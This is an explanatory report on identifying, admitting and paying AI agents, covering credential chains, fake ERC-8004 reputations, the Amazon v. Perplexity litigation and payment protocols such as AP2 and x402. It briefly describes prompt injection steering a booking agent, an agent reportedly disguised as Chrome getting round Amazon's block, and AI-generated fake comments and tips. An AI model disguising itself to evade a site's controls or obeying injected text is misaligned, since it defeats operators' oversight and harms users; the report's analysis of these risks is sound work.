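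A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder carries and shows to others, like a driving licence. The receiver can check the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. Some kinds let the holder reveal one fact, such as being over 18, and hide the rest, such as their date of birth. The receiver still has to decide which issuers to trust.

Public registries help when the parties don't know each other. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis's *ERC-8004* (2025) is a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Its identity registry gives each agent a number linked to a file describing its services, its reputation registry stores clients' ratings, and its validation registry records independent checks of the agent's work.

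*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, service address, software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. None of these tools alone covers the whole list.

### A hotel booking through two agents

Suppose a traveller, Ines, asks a planning agent to arrange a stay in Lisbon. The planning agent hires a specialist booking agent run by another company. If everyone used the tools above, five signed records would document the booking. Existing standards provide the components for these records, though no single standard prescribes all five.

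| Record | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Planning agent's provider | Public keys of the agent and its user; a statement that the provider has checked the user's identity; an expiry date |
| Delegation | Ines, with a key on her phone | One room in Lisbon, 12–15 May, at most €600; permission to hire one other agent; expires in two days |
| Sub-delegation | Planning agent | Booking agent's public key; same dates, at most €540; no further hiring; expires in one hour; fingerprint of Ines's delegation |
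| Booking request | Booking agent | Hotel's web address; room, dates, guest's name and price of €510; the time and a one-off number; fingerprint of the sub-delegation |
| Confirmation | Hotel | Booking number and terms; fingerprint of the request |

The hotel checks the records in reverse order. The booking agent signed the request with its key, the planning agent appointed the booking agent, and Ines appointed the planning agent. Each limit fits inside the one before it, since €510 is less than €540, which is less than €600. The hotel also learns that a provider has checked who Ines is. It gets her name only because hotels need one, and a shop selling a download could have the same assurance without her name.

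The hotel can't learn whether Ines would have wanted this room. If a malicious web page had used prompt injection to steer the planning agent to it, every signature would still be valid. Who pays for the unwanted room is a legal question. The records also don't show which model either agent runs on.

They also don't show whether the booking agent has already used the same delegation at another hotel. A digital record can be shown any number of times, and the one-off number only stops someone from repeating the request at the same hotel. To enforce the "one room" limit, someone has to count the bookings. The planning agent's provider could do this if every hotel checked with it before confirming, but the provider would then know where Ines is staying.

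Showing the sub-delegation also has a drawback, because the hotel can see that the agent may spend €540 and has less reason to offer €510. Ines would be better off if the hotel named its price and the provider answered only yes or no.

### Fake identities in the ERC-8004 registries

The ERC-8004 agent registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent and the entries are public, so the registries are a natural test of what happens when agent identities cost almost nothing. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

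| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

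At these prices, 10,000 fake reputations would cost about $550 on Ethereum and $27 on Base. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. According to *AgentValve* (2026), more than 98 per cent of the ratings include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, and one top rating is enough to lift the median rated agent above a score of 90. Reviewers are flagged as fake based on patterns of coordinated behaviour, which may catch some honest people, but the ratings on Base would still be unreliable unless a very large share of the flags were wrong.

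Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, asked how many registered agents were ready to do business. They checked the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April, for five signs of use beyond registration: descriptive data, a declared service, a rating, a registration on another blockchain and a transfer between wallets. Only 67 agents declared a service, 628 had a rating, and 19 had all of the first four signs. One client wrote 645 of the 980 ratings, and only 18 agents had ratings from more than one client.

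That sample probably makes the registry look worse than it is. Xiong and colleagues counted over 13,000 registrations on the day the registry launched on Ethereum, so the first 10,000 agents apparently all registered that day. Their figure for the larger population is 3 per cent, which is still very low but more than four times the 0.67 per cent of sampled agents that declared a service. The two figures use different definitions.

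Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that ten wallets held 51.4 per cent of the agents they studied, and they also treat this concentration as a sign of immaturity. Spread-out ownership isn't necessarily healthier. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes two ways of inflating a registry. One wallet can register dozens of agents, or many throwaway wallets can register one each. A cap on agents per wallet would not prevent the second. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership is spread quite evenly, yet about 96 per cent of the agents lack a valid file with a service address. Using a larger count, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found that this blockchain held 61.6 per cent of all ERC-8004 identities but only 2.2 per cent of the ratings.

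The studies show that an identifier anyone can create for almost no money carries almost no information about who is behind it. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains that tying an identity to a key does not limit what someone gains by creating more identities. The studies do not show that agent identifiers fail in general, because some people probably register blockchain identities in the hope of free tokens, a motive they would not have with a hotel chain's booking system.

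A better design ties influence to something that a participant can't increase by creating more identities. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, selects jurors in proportion to the money they have deposited, so dividing one deposit among a hundred identities doesn't raise the owner's overall chance of selection. *AgentValve* instead limits how much trust honest agents extend to a group, and adding fake identities to the group doesn't raise that limit. However, deposits give rich participants more influence, and relying on existing trust puts new agents at a disadvantage.

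### Stolen keys, copied agents and shared accounts

Making identifiers expensive does nothing against a thief with a genuine key. NIST observes that developers often leave tokens and API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) unprotected in configuration files and logs. The possible loss is at most

min(*B*, *r* × *c* × *T*),

where *B* is the total budget, *r* the number of purchases per minute, *c* the cap on each purchase and *T* the minutes until the token expires or someone revokes it. At 100 purchases a minute of up to €50 each, a token that lasts a day exposes €7.2 million and one that lasts five minutes exposes €25,000. A total budget of €600 would limit the loss to €600, but again only if somebody counts the spending across all shops.

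Copying is harder to deal with. If someone copies an agent together with its key, the original and the copy produce equally valid signatures. A chip that never releases the key prevents this, although other software on the same machine may still be able to use the chip to sign. An operator can also keep the key but replace the model or its instructions, so the new system carries a record based on the old one's behaviour. Listing the software version in the credential would expose the change, but every update would then require a new credential. Under ERC-8004, each identity is a transferable token and the ratings stay attached to the agent's number, so a fraudster can buy an identity with a good record.

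When several agents share one account, the log can't show which of them acted. NIST describes companies that run agents on an employee's computer under the employee's own login. If the agent deletes a database, the records attribute the deletion to the employee. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) found that Agentverse, a hosting platform with over 36,000 registered agents, stores secrets per account rather than per agent, which weakens the separation between agents. The well-understood remedy is to give each agent its own narrow credential. Large cloud companies already sell systems for this, but Dey and Viradecha note that these are proprietary, and whether an agent can prove its identity on a rival's platform remains unresolved.

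### What standards bodies have produced

NIST started with companies' internal systems. On 5 February 2026 it published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Adoption will be voluntary, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often shape procurement rules and what financial supervisors expect.

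The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since published a summary of them and two blog posts, one in August on bad habits such as shared passwords and one in October, Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November the demonstration project was still being planned. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is further along, but it covers agents that exceed their limits during training and testing, so it's of little use to a hotel. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The government has no unified identity system for its own agents either, as the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*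 (2026).

Ines's booking combines the unresolved cases. Consumers choose their own agents, so the hotel has little control over how those agents identify themselves. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of designing agent credentials tied to a user. Long chains of agents are also unresolved. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, reads the concept paper as not settling what happens when one agent starts another that calls a third. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks handle simple cases and lists delegated authority among the long-term questions.

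Blockchain developers have moved faster, but most of their standards for agents are unfinished. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents, of which two were final and ten were still drafts.

### Anonymity and personhood credentials

All these schemes identify only agents whose operators want them to be recognized. An agent that leaves off its signature looks like any other visitor. To keep such agents out, a site has to ask visitors to prove that they are human, which raises a serious privacy objection.

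One response is to bind every agent to a legal identity, so that victims have someone to sue. But a log of everything a person's agent reads, asks and buys would be an intimate record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues suggest having a trusted intermediary hold the link between agent and person and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a lawsuit. This would protect Ines from the hotel but not from the intermediary, which could suffer a data breach or face a government demand for its data.

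Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed an alternative in August 2024 called the personhood credential. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them only one credential. When the person visits a site, the credential produces a pseudonym from a secret and the site's name. The pseudonym is the same on every visit, so the site can limit each person to one account or ban someone permanently. At another site the pseudonym is different, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link the two pseudonyms. People could also let an agent present proof that there is a person behind it, without revealing who.

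Personhood credentials work well against floods of accounts because they limit how many one person can open, but they leave a cheated hotel with nobody to sue. They also depend on people not renting them out. If credentials rented for $5 each, 10,000 identities would cost $50,000, compared with $27 for fake reputations on Base. That would stop pranksters but not organised crime. People who lack documents or distrust the issuer might lose access to ordinary websites. Enrolment can also be contentious. Kenya in 2023 and Spain in 2024 suspended the operations of World, a company that scans irises to issue proofs of personhood, over its handling of personal data.

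Much of the dispute is about how many transactions need identification. An agent can read a timetable without it, and a deposit may be enough to book a hotel room. A loan needs a legal identity, which banks already ask for. A single rule for all agents would be either too weak for loans or too intrusive for reading timetables.

### A test for judging the task done

An auditor could attempt some attacks and sample real transactions in which one company's agent hired another's. The number of identifiers issued would be a bad measure, given what the ERC-8004 registries contain. The thresholds below are illustrative.

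- With a court order, an investigator can name a person or company answerable for 99 of 100 sampled transactions within two days.
- Services refuse every request outside the stated scope, including one that reuses a spent delegation at a different service.
- Within five minutes of a principal's withdrawing permission, every service in the sample refuses the agent.
- A tester with 10,000 identities gets no more ratings, votes or free trials than a tester with one.
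- Two services that pool their records cannot tell that the same person used both, unless that person gave a name.

A well-run company could probably meet the scope and revocation standards today for agents inside its own systems. Ines's booking probably could not meet them, because the hotel has no common rule for deciding which issuers to trust and no shared service for checking whether another hotel has already used her delegation.

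## Admitting agents to websites and public services

A website that could identify every agent would still have to decide which ones to let in, and the law on that decision is unsettled. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that anti-hacking laws probably do not bar another company's shopping agent from Amazon's store. Within weeks, Amazon was blocking a different agent on other legal grounds. The decision is harder for public services, because a citizen turned away by a benefits office can't go to a competitor.

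### How sites control automated visitors

A robots.txt file is a public list of the programs a site doesn't want and the pages they should not visit. The names on the list correspond to user-agent strings, the short labels that browsers and other programs send with each request. The convention dates from 1994, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) calls it an honour system, since nothing stops a program from ignoring the file. Sites also limit how many requests one internet address or account can make, and many ban robots in their terms of use.

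These controls work reasonably well on crawlers, which copy pages in bulk for search engines or AI training, but much less well on an agent acting for a single customer.

| Control | What it relies on | What happens with a customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Operators who choose to comply | An agent clicking through a site in a browser may never read the file |
| User-agent string | An honest label | An agent built into a browser can carry the browser's label |
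| Rate limit | Bots that make far more requests than people | An agent on a customer's laptop may look like the customer, while a thousand agents in one data centre can look like one very busy visitor |
| Terms of use | A visitor who has agreed to them | The customer has agreed, but the agent's maker may not have |

The blog Educated Guesswork explains that browser agents are hard to exclude because they use the same links, buttons and forms as a person. They work without any support from the site, even if its operator doesn't want them.

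Some sites treat agents and crawlers alike. In November 2025, Modern Retail reported that Amazon's robots.txt file, which already barred OpenAI's training crawler, had begun to bar ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Walmart and eBay had made no such changes when Modern Retail checked their files, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*.

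### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that works like Google Chrome but has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

In an October 2025 letter, Amazon's lawyer wrote that Perplexity had bought goods for its users in 2024 through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and had agreed to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to the letter, Amazon found in August 2025 that the Assistant was shopping in customers' own accounts while Comet was labelled as Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity changed the label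 knowingly. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of agents, found no published user-agent string for Comet and cites outside reports that Comet's string matches Chrome's.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. The CFAA requires Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had indicated that the case was close, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She sided with Amazon that the Assistant needed Amazon's permission even though it had the customers' permission, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).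 The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and told the company to destroy the data the agents had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold while it considered the appeal.

Amazon's best argument was that the shopping was Perplexity's act, because a user types one request and Perplexity's servers then direct the Assistant through the site. It relied on a 2016 case in which the same appeals court held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though users had agreed to share the promotion. Amazon also argues that it can't manage security risks from agents it can't see. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect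 a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Perplexity replied that its computers had never contacted Amazon's. It said that the user's browser did that, and that Perplexity received only screenshots from the user's machine. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, arguing that when Safari fills in a customer's address at checkout, nobody thinks Apple has entered Amazon's computers. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts.

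Amazon has a strong case that agents should identify themselves, since many remedies for an agent's mistakes depend on knowing that an agent was involved. But a label would also have let Amazon block the Assistant. If labelling an agent only gets it excluded, its maker has a strong incentive not to label it.

#### The appeal court's reasoning

The Ninth Circuit reversed the injunction on 4 August 2026. Smith (2026), writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, began with the CFAA's word "whoever", which covers people and companies. Smith concluded that the Assistant could not itself break that law: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".

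The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder. In this case, the court found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry, so it concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. It did not follow the Power Ventures case, partly because the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it. It also applied the rule that ambiguities in a criminal statute count against liability, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users guilty of aiding a crime. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

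The judges considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant "may not" pick the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks in the statement by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and it was a site other than Amazon.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the ruling as a win for users' control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. But the ruling is narrow. The court predicted how two anti-hacking claims would fare, based on an incomplete record, and did not decide questions of contract or tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). It noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

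#### What remains open

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a pop-up citing its Conditions of Use. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation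 could matter a good deal because the judges expressly left room for a different result if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers.

Under the ruling, it also matters a lot where an agent runs. OpenAI's Operator used a browser on OpenAI's own computers, so shops received its requests directly from OpenAI. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. Yet a shopper would hardly notice the difference, and the shop receives the same order either way.

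Greater autonomy also makes it less clear that the user is in charge. "Buy this charger" is a specific instruction, but "keep the office supplied" could lead to purchases months later that nobody specifically requested. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to look closely at what the provider does, and says that beyond some undefined point the provider will become the legally relevant actor. He also asks what the ruling means for users. If they are the ones who access the site, the site may have claims against them, and few people check the terms of every site they visit.

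### Block, identify, charge or build a separate entrance

Blocking agents protects advertising income. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and software doesn't look at adverts the way people do. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon's dispute with Perplexity might be more about this money than about the quality of the shopping experience.

A simple calculation shows when blocking pays. Suppose that a shop earns a margin *m* on each order and *a* from the adverts a person sees on the way to it. An agent's order earns only *m*. If the shop blocks agents, a share *q* of the customers who would have sent one buy elsewhere, and the rest come in person. Blocking then earns (*m* + *a*)(1 − *q*) per order, which is more than *m* as long as

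*q* < *a* / (*m* + *a*).

With a margin of €3 and €2 of advertising, the shop can lose up to 40 per cent of these customers before blocking costs it money. A shop with only €0.20 of advertising can lose about 6 per cent. This may partly explain why a dominant shop with a large advertising business resists agents while others court them. It also fits the judgment in EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* that blocking suits Amazon for now, because few people use shopping agents, but that Amazon will eventually have to open up.

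A site that admits only identified agents can distinguish a customer's assistant from a scraper and trace an agent that causes problems. Signed requests would make an agent's identity hard to forge. But the site can still use that identity to discriminate, for instance by refusing any agent that compares prices.

Charging for access makes most sense for publishers, whose product is the page itself. Cloudflare, which handles over 16 per cent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and offered sites a way to charge per page. According to Cloudflare figures cited by Bandara and colleagues, Google's search crawler takes about 14 pages for each visitor it sends back, OpenAI's takes 1,700 and Anthropic's takes 73,000. These figures describe crawlers and are poor evidence about agents that shop. An agent that buys a kettle brings the shop a sale, and an entry fee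 might send it to a competitor.

A separate interface for agents, with defined commands for searching and ordering, avoids the errors that come from reading screenshots. It's also cheaper, because the agent has less text to process. Bandara and colleagues cite tests in which stripping pages of visual layout cut that text by 67.6 per cent. Such an interface could also address some of Amazon's complaints, such as that Comet didn't let customers add items to an existing delivery. But the site decides what the interface includes, so it could leave out the cheapest offers. An agent that can also use the ordinary website can check for missing offers.

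### The proposal for an agent-first web

Bandara and colleagues argued in June 2026 that an agent acting for a person should have the access that person would have, "no more, no less", instead of being blocked by default. The agent could then read a newspaper the person has paid for, but it could not copy a million pages for resale if the person may not.

Under this proposal, agents would declare what they are doing without having to prove whom they serve. Each request would state the agent's name and version, the kind of user it represents (anonymous, logged in or subscribed), the volume of use it expects, and its purpose, chosen from a fixed list that includes personal use, search and training. The site would then limit how quickly the agent could make requests. Anonymous personal agents would get slow, free access, operators of training crawlers would negotiate a licence, and sites would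 block only malicious behaviour.

This would protect privacy better than attaching a legal name to every request, and sites could adopt it one at a time because servers ignore lines they don't recognise. But a site can't check a stated purpose when the request arrives, and a company collecting training data would save money by declaring "personal use". Bandara and colleagues partly anticipate this by asking operators to sign their declarations, which shows who made a declaration but not whether it is true. The proposal therefore does rely on some proof of identity.

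Speed limits for anonymous users also fail against an operator that invents thousands of them, unless the site asks for something like personhood credentials.

The principle of equal access also doesn't account for the advertising that funds free pages. Bandara and colleagues accept that agents break this funding model, and propose subscriptions priced by the amount of text an agent reads. Publishers would still have to persuade people to pay for what they now read for free.

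### Services that effort used to ration

Many services are free but tedious to use, and the tedium keeps demand within what the staff can handle. The German social courts mentioned earlier lost much of that protection in 2025, and other services have had similar trouble.

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, reported that one scientist had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. It suspected that AI tools had written some of the applications submitted in bulk, and it now accepts at most six a year from each lead researcher. The curl project, which maintains a widely used free program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Fewer than 5 per cent of the reports it received in 2025 described real flaws, down from more than 15 per cent in earlier years, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the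 payments in January 2026.

Public comments are vulnerable in another way, because officials may treat their number as a measure of opinion. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region rejected limits on gas heaters, seven to five, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a campaign had used an AI-based platform to generate the comments. When the agency contacted some of the people named on the comments, at least three said they knew nothing about them. These replies are too few to show how many comments were false, and they don't show that the comments changed any votes.

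Booking systems had problems with bots before AI agents existed. British resellers used simple bots to book driving tests that cost £62, and Britain's National Audit Office found in 2025 that learners were paying as much as £500 for them. Rules against bots often block honest helpers too. When the government decided that only learners could book their tests, it also stopped instructors from booking for their pupils.

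#### A queue before and after

A hypothetical office can decide 100 complaints a week. Writing a complaint takes an evening, so only 90 arrive, of which 60 are well founded. AI agents then remove that effort, and 180 arrive. Eighty of these are well founded, 20 more than before, because the effort had deterred some people with good cases. Of the 100 weak ones, 60 come from ten people who file six each. Staff can't tell the weak complaints from the well-founded ones without reading them.

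The backlog grows by 80 complaints a week and reaches 4,160 after a year, which is about 42 weeks' work for the office. Only 80 of every 180 complaints are well founded, so the office decides about 44 good ones a week, fewer than it did when complaints were harder to write. The table compares some remedies. It assumes that a refundable deposit of €20 would deter 80 of the weak complaints and 10 of the good ones each week.

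| Arrangement | Complaints a week | Good ones decided a week | Wait after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes an evening | 90 | 60 | Days |
| Writing is free | 180 | 44 | 42 weeks |
| Free, with one complaint per person a week | 130 | 62 | 16 weeks |
| Free, with a deposit | 90 | 70 | Days |
| Free, with 100 chosen by lottery | 180 | 44 | Days, but 80 people's complaints or copies go unread |
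| Free, with capacity raised to 200 | 180 | 80 | Days |

The last row gives the strongest support for the view that existing systems will adapt. If AI also helps the staff, the office can serve more people with valid complaints than before. Such help is plausible for sorting letters and finding duplicates, but harder in a court, where a judge has to hear both sides.

#### Limits, deposits and lotteries

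Per-person limits work where a service already knows its users, as the National Institutes of Health does. They do not suit an anonymous tip line, although an AI model has already sent a false tip to one police force. They can also harm a charity that files complaints for hundreds of clients, unless the limit applies to each client rather than the charity.

A public service that charges a refundable deposit doesn't have to judge whether AI wrote a claim. This matters because a person with a good claim may need AI to write it. But someone still has to decide who gets the money back, and a deposit large enough to deter a company's bot may be far too high for a person on benefits. Waiving the deposit for poorer applicants helps only if they don't have to fill in another long form to get the waiver.

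Lotteries remove the advantage of speed. They suit driving tests and concert tickets better than legal rights, because a court can't draw lots to decide which unlawful evictions to hear. People can also improve their odds by submitting duplicate entries, unless each person is counted only once. In the example above, one entry has a 56 per cent chance of selection, but someone who submits six has about a 99 per cent chance of having at least one selected.

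The US lottery for H-1B skilled-worker visas shows how the remedies work together. In 2023 an entry cost $10 and each one was a separate chance, so workers had better odds if several employers entered them. That year, 408,891 eligible entries were for people with more than one. The next year the government drew people instead of entries, and the number of such entries fell to 47,314. In 2025 it raised the fee to $215, and the number fell to 7,828. Entries for people with only one also fell by about a fifth that year, so the fee may have deterred some honest applicants, though other things changed as well.

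### How to tell whether access works

An auditor could run these checks instead of counting the sites that admit agents, because a count would miss much of the problem. The thresholds are only illustrative.

- The same agent attempts 100 shopping and booking tasks twice, once labelled as an agent and once disguised as an ordinary browser. It succeeds at least as often with the label.
- Every site that refuses agents states its rule in a form that software can read, and lets the customer complete the task in person.
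- In a drill, a public service receives ten times its usual number of requests, and the median wait for ordinary applicants rises by no more than a tenth.
- After a service introduces a limit or deposit, people without a bank card, smartphone or fixed address still file as many well-founded requests as before.

Amazon would fail the labelling check today, because an agent that identifies itself there risks being blocked immediately. A grant funder that knows every applicant by name has a fair chance of passing the drill. An anonymous complaints line can't identify complainants, so it would probably have to read complaints faster to pass.

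## Authorising, disputing and reversing payments by agents

A shop that admits an agent still needs to know that it can keep the money, and whoever sent the agent needs a way to get the money back if the purchase goes wrong. Card payments meet both needs fairly well when people do the buying, but they depend on a human cardholder at four points.

### Where a card payment presumes a person

Suppose Marta buys a jacket online for $180. The shop's payment processor sends her card details through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. Before approving the payment, the bank may authenticate her by sending a code to her phone or asking for a fingerprint. The bank assumes that whoever holds the phone is the buyer. An agent shopping for Marta can't complete this step without access to her phone. If it can read her messages, it can enter the code itself, and the bank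 will take it for Marta.

The bank's fraud software then compares the purchase with her habits. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), based on a symposium held by this trade group for US retail banks, notes that such software may flag a payment made far from the customer's home. An agent may run in a data centre a thousand miles away. If the bank relaxes the rule to accommodate agents, it will also miss more payments made by thieves.

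Marta's click on "buy", next to a picture and a price, is the evidence that she wanted this jacket. When an agent buys for her, she consents earlier and in more general terms, and she may learn about the jacket only afterwards.

If the jacket never arrives, Marta can ask for a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. Her bank recovers the money from the shop's bank, which recovers it from the shop, and the shop can contest the claim. This procedure relies on Marta knowing what she ordered and on the number of disputes being modest, but a faulty agent with a million users could buy the wrong thing for all of them in one morning.

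### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates in place of the buyer's click. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. If Marta asks her agent to buy a jacket for up to $200 while she sleeps, for example, mandates would record that permission. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay for.

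1. The agent drafts both mandates in "open" form, with limits but no particular jacket: one jacket, at most $200, valid until tomorrow. They include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows Marta the limits and she signs. Ordinary software must run this screen, never a language model.
3. The agent chooses a jacket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the item and price.
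4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this purchase, which contain a fingerprint of the shop's checkout.
5. The company that holds Marta's payment details, called the credential provider, checks the purchase against her limits and releases a payment credential for it.
6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way, and its processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.
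7. Signed receipts record whether each side accepted.

If Marta is awake, she can approve the final jacket herself, which is close to an ordinary online purchase.

These records can prove which limits Marta approved and that the jacket fell within them, but not that the limits captured what she wanted. If she needed a waterproof jacket and the mandate specifies only "jacket, up to $200", a jacket that leaks passes every check. Better evidence therefore protects the shop and the banks at least as much as it protects Marta, because she would find it harder to deny having agreed.

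An open mandate should authorise only one purchase, so AP2 prohibits the agent from presenting a mandate again unless the first attempt was refused. But the specification warns that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker", and a compromised agent could ignore this rule. A credential provider can prevent reuse by keeping a record of the mandates it has honoured. If Marta has cards with two providers, they would have to share those records to prevent a second purchase, a problem similar to ensuring that Ines gets only one hotel room.

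AP2 also leaves for later how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another, how banks should use the records to settle a dispute, and how long anyone must keep those records.

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2, which added purchases made without the user present. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for such purchases, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard framework called Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group responsible, so the companies whose rules decide most card disputes are helping to write the standard. For now AP2 is a published design, and its wide support among companies is weak evidence that many shoppers use it.

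### Agent tokens on the card networks

Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agent payments in 2025. The schemes build on tokens, the stand-in card numbers that phones already use for contactless payment. A cardholder enrols a card with an agent, the bank authenticates the cardholder once, and the network issues a token that works only for that agent. This lets the network recognise each payment as an agent's and apply limits to it. If someone steals the token, the bank can cancel it without replacing the card.

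A valid token proves that the cardholder enrolled this agent, but by itself it doesn't prove that they approved a particular purchase. Verifiable Intent and AP2 are meant to provide that proof. Reversal works as it does for any other card payment, through the bank and the chargeback rules. Shops need few changes to accept these tokens, which gives the card schemes a large advantage over any payment system that has to recruit shops one at a time.

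Use seems to have begun slowly. At the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium in autumn 2025, bankers and technology companies largely agreed that deployment was still limited. Insurance Edge's *When AI Agents Start Making Purchases, How Should the Payments Industry Respond?* (2026) reported in April that Santander and Mastercard had recently completed what they described as the first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a bank's infrastructure. The volume of such payments is probably still small, since a single one was reported as news.

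### x402 and the one-cent purchase

Agents may also want to buy things that people never buy singly, such as one stock price or one page of a database. Take a purchase of one cent and an illustrative card fee of 30 cents plus 2.9 per cent. The fee is

$0.30 + 0.029 × $0.01 = $0.30029,

which is about thirty times the price. At these rates a purchase has to be worth at least $4.23 before the fee falls to a tenth of the price.

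x402 avoids the card networks. It takes its name from a code, 402 or "payment required", that early web standards reserved and that websites hardly ever sent. An agent asks a server for data, and the server answers with the code, a price and an address for payment. The agent signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar), and repeats the request with the transfer attached. The server, or a company working for it, checks and settles the transfer on a blockchain and sends the data. Neither side needs to have opened an account with the other.

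This works only if the transfer is cheap. On some blockchains it is, as the low price of fake reputations on Base showed.

Sellers can also reduce the card fee without a new payment system. If a seller adds up 1,000 one-cent purchases and charges the card $10 once, the fee is 59 cents, or 5.9 per cent. Cloud computing companies bill in a similar way. So x402's advantage is narrower than the thirtyfold fee suggests. It helps most when an agent buys once from each of many sellers that are new to it, and nobody can add the purchases up.

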